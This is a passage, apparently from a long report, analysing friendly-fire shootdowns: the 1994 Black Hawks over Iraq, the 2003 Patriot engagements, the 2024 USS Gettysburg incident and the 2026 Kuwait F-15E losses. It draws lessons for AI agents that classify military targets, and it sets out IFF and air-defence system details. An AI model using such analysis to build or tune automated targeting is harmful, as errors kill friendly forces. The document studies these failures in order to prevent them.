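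On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot stated that his first identification attempt got no Mode 1 reply but did get a positive reply in Mode 4, which is encrypted. Nine days later he testified that the Mode 4 reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to a system anomaly. If his first statement was accurate, the Mode 4 reply was the best evidence he had that morning, but he gave more weight to the later lack of replies.

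An agent that stored only the latest IFF result for each contact would lose such a reply in the same way. If it kept the whole history, it could report that the contact had once given a valid encrypted reply and request another check before anyone fired. The reply might still be false or come from a different aircraft, but waiting to find out would have done little harm that day.

Neither the board nor GAO could determine why the fighters received no lasting Mode 4 reply. In tests, the lead aircraft's interrogator worked, but the wingman's could not display Mode 4 signals from the test equipment. Pilots who had flown the same two jets just before and just after the shootdown reported no trouble. The crash and fire destroyed one helicopter's transponder. The other had been switched on, but the laboratory could not tell whether it had been fully working. The board president listed wrongly loaded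 codes as a possible cause, but the commander of the US Army in Europe objected that nothing in the board's report supported this.

### What the radar aircraft's crew could have seen

The AWACS recorded its data on magnetic tape, so investigators could replay the minutes before the shootdown. The helicopters' replies in Modes 1 and 2 began intermittently about seven minutes before it, became more frequent over the next three minutes, and were continuous for the two minutes after that. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the consoles for the crew to tell them apart.

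The AWACS crew, who were in radio contact with the fighters, therefore had the information that could have saved the helicopters. A program with access to both feeds could have matched the fighters' "unknown" contacts to the friendly replies and warned everyone several minutes before the first missile, which is the best argument for automation in this case. The conflict alerts in NATO's standard identification process are meant for this kind of disagreement between sources.

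An agent would need access to both feeds, though. With only the fighters' results, it would have had the same incomplete picture as the pilots. If it had looked at the AWACS display only when the pilots were ready to fire, it would have found that the symbols had run together.

### From unknown to hostile

Because the pilots received no electronic answer, the rules required them to identify the aircraft by eye. Each made a single pass. The lead pilot told GAO that he looked for three to four seconds, and the wingman said that he looked for two to three, from farther away. The board filmed an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk from various heights and distances, and its president concluded that the pilots were unlikely to have seen the markings because they had been too fast, too high or too far away. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on side-mounted wings. The pilots said that they did not recognise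 the difference between a Black Hawk fitted this way and the Hind, a Soviet-designed attack helicopter that carries weapons in the same place.

The lead pilot saw no Iraqi flag or hostile behaviour. He told GAO that he assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, although he acknowledged that Hinds there could have been Syrian or Iranian. The visual check was supposed to provide new evidence, but he inferred that the helicopters were Iraqi mostly from their location, which seemed suspicious only because nobody had told him about the friendly flight.

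The lead pilot then asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement that there were two Hinds, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. An officer who examined the charges against the wingman thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before getting the answer. The lead pilot shot down one helicopter, and the wingman shot down the other at the lead pilot's direction.

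So the second opinion was not a second identification. AI agents that exchange messages could easily make the same mistake, for example if one asks another to confirm two hostile helicopters and gets back "two helicopters confirmed". Separate fields for "I detect it" and "I have identified it" would prevent this confusion, but they would not help if the second agent had copied its identification from the first.

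An officer aboard the AWACS aircraft, called the Airborne Command Element, could still have used his authority to stop the attack. Standing orders required pilots to report to him when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. The pilots did not report, but he knew about the interception and was considering whether it might be an Iraqi trap. He testified that he did not intervene because he thought the pilots had not yet committed themselves to an attack and did not expect them to react so quickly.

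The officer was silent because he was still thinking, not because he agreed. GAO cautioned that it is hard to predict whether the outcome would have changed if the pilots had contacted him directly.

The F-15 pilots had no need to act so quickly. The helicopters threatened nobody and were flying away from the area the coalition was protecting. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone. The task force commander attributed part of the haste to rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had the only previous shootdown in the operation. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. Developers who reward an AI agent for producing targets quickly would create a similar pressure.

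### Individual mistakes and drifting practice

The board president described a chain of events that started with unclear guidance from the operation's task force and ended with the two pilots' errors. An official at Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter command, counted more than 130 mistakes. People still disagree about which ones mattered most. The Air Force's task force concluded that two crews performed badly and that the incident did not indicate a larger problem. Several officials in the operation blamed poor discipline among the F-15 pilots. A week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from a command officer on AWACS to break off an interception.

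Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, put more weight on how the whole operation had changed over three years. In *Friendly Fire* (2000) he called this "practical drift". Each unit adapts the written rules to its own daily work, and the differences stay hidden until units have to rely on one another. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, analysed the same shootdown in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argued that it was a failure of control across the system, in which people at several levels had wrong ideas of where the aircraft were and who was responsible for them.

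The Black Hawks' use of the wrong Mode 1 code fits Snook's account well. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the outside code inside the zone and that nobody had told them this was wrong. The discipline explanation also has support, because the F-15 pilots had read the order requiring them to report the interception. But more disciplined pilots would have faced the same missing replies and incomplete schedule.

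Drift is a particular problem for an AI agent configured from official documents. Such an agent would have expected the inside code from every friendly aircraft and treated an ordinary Black Hawk flight as a discrepancy. Its operators would then have had to notice that the helicopter crews were following a custom the documents did not mention.

Afterwards, commanders put helicopter flight times on the daily schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades. The radios and stripes are useful because they do not depend on IFF. Commanders also required spoken confirmation, before each aircraft entered the zone, that its Mode 4 worked. This check could reveal a faulty transponder while the aircraft was still safe.

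### USS Gettysburg and its own carrier's aircraft

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and cruise missiles from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Shortly before two in the morning, an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other aircraft was approaching the carrier to land. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired a missile at it. The two aviators ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The cruiser then fired at a second Super Hornet about a minute behind. Its pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

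TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a defence news article on the Navy's investigation, describes problems with nearly every source that could have identified the jets. One of the cruiser's helicopters was landing, so the ship reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. The crew therefore probably had less tracking history on each contact, which made identification harder because operators can more easily recognise an aircraft they have followed since take-off than one that has just appeared.

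The investigators also found that Link 16 had been unreliable. Its performance aboard the cruiser had been noticeably worse for weeks, and the ship had lost the network many times in the preceding days and hours. Their findings mention a "Link 16 PPLI issue", a problem with friendly aircraft's position messages, but TWZ does not explain the fault. The messages might have stopped, arrived late or failed to attach to the right tracks. These faults would need different remedies, because an agent could detect a late message from its timestamp, but a message on the wrong track could look normal.

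The IFF system had several intermittent faults. Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, told investigators about stale IFF data, Mode 5 replies that did not appear on the display and IFF tracks that spiralled. They also described replies that did not match the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships and aircraft share radar measurements.

A stale reply can leave a friendly mark where an aircraft used to be. An uncorrelated reply may reach the ship without being matched to the radar track the crew is judging. Either way, an aircraft with a working transponder can appear not to be replying. Pentagon testers had found related weaknesses in their 2013 Mode 5 exercise. TWZ does not link those weaknesses to the 2024 faults, but they show that gaps between IFF and the ship's other systems were a known type of problem.

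The watchstanders did not know that the IFF system had failed, because the faults had not been properly reported up the chain of command. This is a real case of the interrogator with an undetected fault. An agent could have taken the system's condition into account only if somebody had recorded it in a form the agent could read, so access to the ship's maintenance records would not have been enough if the sailors had not entered the fault.

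Several of the problems were separate breakdowns that happened to overlap, unlike a single false satellite position that spreads through several feeds. The two cases could still look similar on the consoles. A person or an AI agent might count the missing IFF reply, the missing friendly report and the short radar history as three signs of an enemy, when all three came from faults on the friendly side.

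Training and human error also contributed. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the strike group, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not taken part in planning the previous day's attack on the Houthis. Crew members were confused about what they were shooting at and either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information.

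Navy investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible and concluded that his "decision to shoot was wrong" given all the information available to him. They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation, and that his team was unable to help him regain it. Their finding implies that the remaining evidence should have been enough to prevent the shot, even with the equipment in that state. For instance, an aircraft approaching its own carrier is in a place where friendly aircraft are common. An AI agent that gave little weight to such context, because it was harder to turn into data than an IFF result, could repeat the captain's mistake.

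After the shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF interoperability fault affected more than the Gettysburg. A surface warfare officer told reporters that it was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the board. More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting. The officer also said the Navy had found software problems in Aegis, the combat system that tracks targets and controls weapons on its cruisers and destroyers. Another senior officer said corrections since the shootdown had cost over $55 million.

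If the captain had asked another Aegis ship whether it was getting a friendly reply, that ship might have had the same software defect and given the same wrong answer. A visual check by a fighter or a radio call to the pilot would not have depended on that software.

Once the crew had mistaken a returning jet for a cruise missile, they treated the next jet as one too and fired a second missile. The 1994 pilots likewise shot down both helicopters on one identification. An AI agent could repeat a mistake more widely, since a rule that misidentifies one friendly aircraft will misidentify every aircraft that produces the same data, and the agent may be able to process many of them within seconds. Stopping to check the first engagement before allowing the next would be a sensible safeguard, although a crew under real missile attack may not have time.

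### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Most of what the public knows about the third case comes from unnamed sources. The official account is a short release from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, titled *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). According to the release, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E Strike Eagles during the war with Iran, at about seven in the morning local time on 2 March 2026. The combat at the time included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six aviators ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

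"Air defences" can mean missile batteries on the ground or fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the episode believed that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. CENTCOM declined to comment on this. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, says that the Journal's sources knew about the initial findings but that Reuters could not independently verify the account.

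A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the incident was "perplexing". A pilot on an air-defence mission should first interrogate the other aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly reply comes back, fly closer to look. He added that even if the F-15Es had their transponders off, an attack would not have been justified without some sign of hostile intent. The magazine reported that it was unclear whether their IFF was on. He also thought the survival of all six aviators suggested heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind, which fits the account of a fighter attack but doesn't prove it.

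The Kuwaitis had reason to expect an attack. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait. A source told the Journal that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the American jets flying towards them. The Kuwaiti defence ministry said its forces had confronted a number of hostile aerial targets around dawn on the day of the shootdown.

An attack makes it more likely that an approaching aircraft is an enemy, but it may also bring more friendly fighters into the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that some 200 fighters had taken part in the US operation by 3 March. An agent that raised its estimate of enemy aircraft after each attack, but not its estimate of friendly ones, would overestimate the chance that a silent contact was hostile. Nobody has established that the Kuwaiti pilot or his controllers made this error.

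Jamming could in principle have blocked an IFF reply or a radio warning, but neither CENTCOM nor the sources of these press reports have attributed the shootdown to it. A switched-off transponder, an outdated code or a pilot who never interrogated the jets would each explain a missing reply, but they have not cited these causes either. All of these explanations remain unverified, and it is not publicly known whether a reply was missing.

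Later publications have confirmed the losses without explaining them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) includes the three jets among 81 US aircraft reportedly lost or damaged in the war. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in late September that the investigation was still open and that public information had not yet clarified all the factors behind the misidentification. The US military is also investigating the loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*.

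### What investigators can recover

Investigators can reconstruct events well when machines have recorded them. From the AWACS tape, they worked out when the helicopters' replies appeared and in which minutes a warning was still possible. They had more trouble establishing what the F-15 pilots had seen on their own displays. The lead pilot's statement differed from his later testimony, and the board president told GAO that this made it difficult to determine even how many times the pilot had interrogated the helicopters. An AI agent that saved every input, with its source and time of arrival, would remove much of this uncertainty.

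Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from these investigations. The Navy redacted the names of those responsible for the Gettysburg shootdown and any punishments they received. A senior officer told reporters that accountability measures had been taken but that he felt no obligation to publish them. Outsiders can learn about the equipment without the names, but they need a clear description of each technical fault. A designer can learn very little from a brief reference to a "PPLI issue".

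Investigations of shootdowns also cannot show how often a missing reply leads to one, because they leave out the flights on which the same fault did no harm. Before April 1994, coalition crews had flown more than 50,000 hours over northern Iraq without a major accident, and the helicopter pilots must have used the wrong Mode 1 code on many of those flights. Near misses also go largely uncounted in public. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*, a US official told CNN, without giving figures, that near-fratricide incidents had been common in the Strait of Hormuz because crews have to get close to Iranian drones and missiles to shoot them down.

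None of the published findings in the three cases involves spoofing. The Navy's findings about faulty equipment and poor procedure are enough to explain the shootdown by the Gettysburg. The evidence from 1994 is less complete, because nobody has explained the missing Mode 4 replies, and either deliberate interference or a broken interrogator can keep a reply from appearing on a pilot's screen. But AWACS was receiving the helicopters' Mode 1 and Mode 2 replies at the time, and neither the board nor GAO blamed enemy action for the fighters' failure to receive them.

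## Accident investigations: the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet. The shootdowns are the closest well-documented precedent for an AI agent striking its own side, because software labeled the aircraft hostile and people accepted the label. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994, by contrast, made the misidentification themselves.

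### Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the tracks. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must authorise firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that one of the contractor's engineers told him the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more cluttered airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely. Hawley's early work supported the view that the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service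 in 1984, the Army's guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to direct each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, though Patriots shot none down. He thinks the Army left the war trusting the mode far too much.

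In 2003 the batteries' job was again to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The crews' screens showed both aircraft that the batteries destroyed as missiles, the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic one.

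### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Just after it began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a radar symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the contact, got no IFF reply and fired. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

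An RAF board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the inquiry, lists eight contributory factors without ranking them.

One factor in the Tornado shootdown was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as soon as it started to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the weapons Iraq was known to have. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis, describes the descent as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the runway and then dives, so a routine precaution resembled an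 attack.

The software also counted the lack of an IFF reply towards labelling a contact an anti-radiation missile, because a real one never answers an IFF query. The board concluded that a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the label and the shot. Since the label already depended partly on the missing reply, anyone who took its absence as confirmation of the label would have counted the same evidence twice.

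The Tornado's IFF equipment probably had a fault that the crew could not detect. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 equipment successfully before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The board judged a power supply failure the most likely explanation, since some such failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew about the fault.

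A British missile unit near the base regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft. It did not report the Tornado or log a fault. McCarthy points out that the unit may have had an equipment failure of its own, never interrogated the aircraft, or missed the lack of a reply. Any of these would leave the same blank entry as a successful check.

The Patriot battery also lacked the Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft were using, though its Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout. The board believed that the missing codes made the accident more likely, and McCarthy calls the codes a double-check on Mode 4. But they would not have helped if the power failure in the Tornado disabled its whole IFF set, because the aircraft could not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

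Information from outside the battery would have been more useful. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link to battalion headquarters and could reach it only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The Cove, an Australian Army professional-education site, reports that the other Tornado's IFF was functioning, so a shared air picture could have shown the unidentified aircraft flying home alongside one identified as friendly.

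Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute. The Cove repeats that figure and gives three minutes from the missile classification to the Tornado's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report on how the Army had handled the human side of the system, gives less than ten seconds, but only in a passing remark about how little time crews have against ballistic missiles. The board's figure is better because the board was reconstructing this particular event. Either way, McCarthy judged that the voice relay was too slow for the crew to ask headquarters about the contact.

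The crew might also have avoided the shootdown by waiting. The board found that if they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed soldiers.

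McCarthy's thesis, which applies a method developed by his supervisor Nancy Leveson, traces the missing protections to commands well above the battery.

| Missing protection | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|
| Narrower missile criteria | Battalion headquarters, by voice, for the crew to enter by hand |
| Proof that the Tornado's IFF worked in flight | The RAF air wing, with a query and reply after take-off |
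| An approach route that took account of Patriot batteries | The air operations command |
| Warning of friendly aircraft nearby | The land operations command |
| A full IFF check as a condition of flying | The combined headquarters over both |

His comment on ground tests also applies to software that checks its own data. People testing an aircraft's IFF would presumably use the codes they have just loaded, so the test can show that the equipment works but not that the codes are right.

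### The F-16 that fired back

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock-on as preparation to fire at the jet. The Defense Science Board counts the incident as fratricide by the F-16, whose pilot believed he was attacking an enemy missile battery.

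A Patriot crew destroyed a friendly aircraft because they feared an anti-radiation missile, and one day later another friendly aircraft hit a Patriot with such a missile. Each side took the other's behaviour as evidence of an attack. Two AI agents protecting different units could make the same mistake, and the exchange might be over before either headquarters learned of it.

It is unclear whether anybody was at the Patriot's controls. *Air Defense* (2003), an account on the military news site StrategyPage, claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. No official finding confirms this. If it is true, the F-16's pilot was reacting to an automated system, and no person had decided to track the aircraft.

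There were other close calls. *Fact*, an article in The National Interest, quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that "more than a few" aircrews had to manoeuvre hard, release decoy chaff and call the AWACS controllers to make a Patriot break its lock. After the death of Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, UPI (2003) reported that he had listed avoiding American Patriots among his main concerns in his last e-mail home.

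### The F/A-18 over Karbala

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a safeguard. According to Hawley's 2017 account, batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

On 2 April, White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk past Karbala, in central Iraq, with another F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on a summary that Central Command released 20 months later. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which then also marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and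 the unit they were defending. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors.

Three parts of the air-defence network agreed, but they did not classify the track independently. The centre had marked the track after hearing from the first battery, so its assessment relied at least partly on that battery's report. The two batteries had separate radars, but both were Patriots, so a weakness in how Patriot classified tracks could affect them both. This is the correlated error described in the theory section, and here people had to act on it within seconds.

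The Central Command summary did not explain how anyone could mistake an aircraft for a much faster ballistic missile. Hawley says that no ballistic missile existed and that the crews fired at a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. In his account, the interceptor's own seeker switched on near the predicted target, found no missile and homed in on White's jet.

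These accounts differ on whether the batteries misread a real aircraft or tracked a phantom, which matters for the design of an AI agent. Better classification might have saved White if the aircraft was real, but if the track was a phantom, an IFF query would have had no friendly object to identify, and the agent would have had to question whether the contact existed at all. Hawley had worked with the Army's investigators and their documents, so his explanation deserves weight, but Central Command did not publish the technical evidence.

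According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the launchers prepared but did not intend to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, however, and the first launcher to become ready fired on its own. The director either did not know that the batteries were in that mode or forgot it under pressure. The Central Command summary says the centre ordered the launch, which may be an outside account of the same command.

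The second look failed because the same action both prepared a weapon and released it. A person supervising an AI agent could make the same mistake by approving a step that sounds preparatory, such as assigning a weapon to a target, when an earlier setting allows the agent to fire as soon as a weapon is available. Separate commands for preparing and firing, with the current mode displayed beside both, would be safer.

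### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but the public summary covers all three incidents. According to the summary, the incidents involved complex chains of events, and the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

The board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, and none of the nine did any damage. For the friendly-fire incidents, the summary names three shortfalls:

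- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Exercises had shown this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair.
- Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis did not share and match their tracks as commanders tended to assume. A battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak link to its own battalion.
- The operating procedure was largely automatic, and training taught operators to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war aircraft from the coalition outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one.

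Coalition flights so outnumbered missiles that even a good classifier could be dangerous. If software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would mislabel about four of the war's 41,000 coalition flights, and nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. The board made a similar point about IFF. With some 60 Patriot units and that many flights, batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare IFF failures could cause a shootdown.

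It recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, connecting the air-defence systems better and giving operators more control over major actions.

### Two engagements out of eleven

The figure most often associated with these incidents, from Hawley's 2007 report, is that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the war were fratricides. US units made 11 engagements, of which nine hit ballistic missiles and two destroyed the Tornado and the F/A-18. The count excludes the F-16 incident because the Patriot did not fire.

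Two of the 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, but so few events are a poor guide to the future. If the 11 were a random sample, the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The 18 per cent also does not measure how often Patriot endangered friendly aircraft. There were two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition flights, or one in 20,500, which explains why a commander might have thought the system safe. The 18 per cent is more relevant to an officer deciding whether to trust a hostile label, because it is the share of engagements following such labels that hit a friendly aircraft.

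Hawley's team investigated in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss. Vane worried about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation". The researchers read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around the base and watched Patriot crews train.

Investigators found that a series of operational tests before the war had already shown that the automated firing logic sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the operators' training and procedures never took it into account. Drills rewarded crews for carrying out routines quickly, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley also cites the Army's board of inquiry, which considered Patriot too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

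In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that it had written partly to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley's team observed the test and reported that friendly-fire engagements, dropped or mismatched tracks and lost network connections were still far too frequent.

### Was the automation to blame?

Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules.

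The F/A-18 case is less clear. Central Command again decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, but NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same investigation's finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated". That article is a rewritten copy of a news story, so it is a weak source. Hawley also reports that the Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, and he maintains that the crews in both shootdowns did as they were trained.

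The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed the rules, but that doesn't show the automation was sound. The rules let a crew fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and the software had classified the Tornado as one, so following the rules meant accepting that classification. The British board could therefore clear the crew and still list the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the training among the causes. A more careful crew under the same rules might well have fired too. In the Gettysburg case, by contrast, Navy investigators concluded that the captain had enough information to know better.

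The Tornado shootdown had causes besides automation. The aircraft would have survived with a working transponder, and probably with a data link or another half-minute of waiting. The automation also made the nine successful interceptions possible. The 1994 shootdown shows that people can misidentify friendly aircraft without being misled by software.

Hawley is not a neutral judge, because he had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode and saw the shootdowns as confirmation. But the pre-war tests support him, and both the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board criticised the way training taught crews to trust the system. Accident reports cannot establish whether the same crews would have fired without the missile label. Answering that requires experiments on trust in automation.

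The remedy is also disputed. The Defense Science Board wanted more human control, while Hawley came to doubt that people can reliably supervise such a system at all, because they are poor at staying alert through hours of inactivity and then grasping a complicated situation in a minute. He argues that an automated weapon operated by a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, regardless of policy.

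After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that phase of the war. The restriction protected aircraft, but it largely took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask for permission to fire at a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that, luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later added situations like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications, though by 2017 it had not made the training substantially longer.

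### How far the comparison with an AI agent goes

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the F/A-18 shootdown as *Incident 445*, although the entry wrongly calls Patriot a Navy system. The shootdowns do resemble an AI accident in how information reached people. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol that already combined the aircraft's flight path with its failure to reply to identification signals, and they could not easily tell how much each had contributed. An officer who reads "hostile, high confidence" in an AI agent's summary would face the same difficulty.

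Patriot's software, however, applied fixed rules, so engineers could find the criteria that the Tornado had met and narrow them. An agent built on a language model would be harder to fix this way, but it could consider factors that Patriot's criteria left out. The contact was descending towards a friendly airfield and following the published speed and height procedures for returning aircraft. An agent given that information might have concluded that it was a Tornado coming home. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the battery lacked much of the information.

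Patriot also had a narrow task: classifying and intercepting flying objects. It could not search maintenance records or ask another unit what it saw. An agent with those abilities has more chances to catch an error but also more inputs that can be wrong, and its mistakes could affect ground targets and artillery as well as aircraft.

The most important difference from a spoofing attack is that none of the published findings on the 2003 shootdowns involves false data from an adversary. Investigators blamed a transponder fault, missing equipment, broad criteria and, for the F/A-18, radar interference that nobody has described as deliberate. Those faults had to coincide by chance, and they led to two shootdowns in 41,000 flights. An adversary who understood the system could try to create the same conditions deliberately and repeatedly, so the 2003 rate is not an estimate of the risk under spoofing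 or jamming. The same weakness would remain under attack, because the crew that shot down the Tornado could not tell an aircraft with a broken transponder from an enemy missile, and could not have recognised one whose transponder was jammed either.

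## Case reports from the ground: wrong, late and missing friendly positions

The aircraft in the earlier cases all carried some form of IFF, but ground troops usually have no equivalent. In 2007 Rasmussen wrote that no universal system existed for positively identifying friendly forces, and that aircraft and ships had received proportionally more attention than ground units. Soldiers therefore depend mostly on others knowing where they are.

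More accurate bombs have made that knowledge more important. According to Rasmussen, the radius within which half of all bombs land fell from more than 3,300 feet in the Second World War to less than ten feet in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. Aircrews also increasingly drop bombs on coordinates that someone else supplies. When a bomb lands within a few metres of its aim point, nearly all the remaining danger to friendly troops comes from the coordinates.

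### The battery change of December 2001

On 5 December 2001, US Special Forces soldiers were north of Kandahar with the Afghan leader Hamid Karzai and his fighters. Their commander asked for air strikes on Taliban positions across a river, but a B-52 bomber instead dropped a satellite-guided 2,000-pound bomb on the Americans and their allies. The bomb killed three US soldiers and many Afghans. Flying glass cut Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader the same day.

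The most detailed explanation comes from an unnamed senior defence official cited in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), a Washington Post report. An Air Force controller on the ground was using a GPS receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban outpost. Minutes earlier, he had calculated them in degrees, minutes and seconds for a strike by a Navy F/A-18. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so he did the calculation again and recorded the result. Then the battery died. When he replaced it, the receiver restarted showing its own location, as it was programmed to do. He didn't realise this and sent the bomber the American position.

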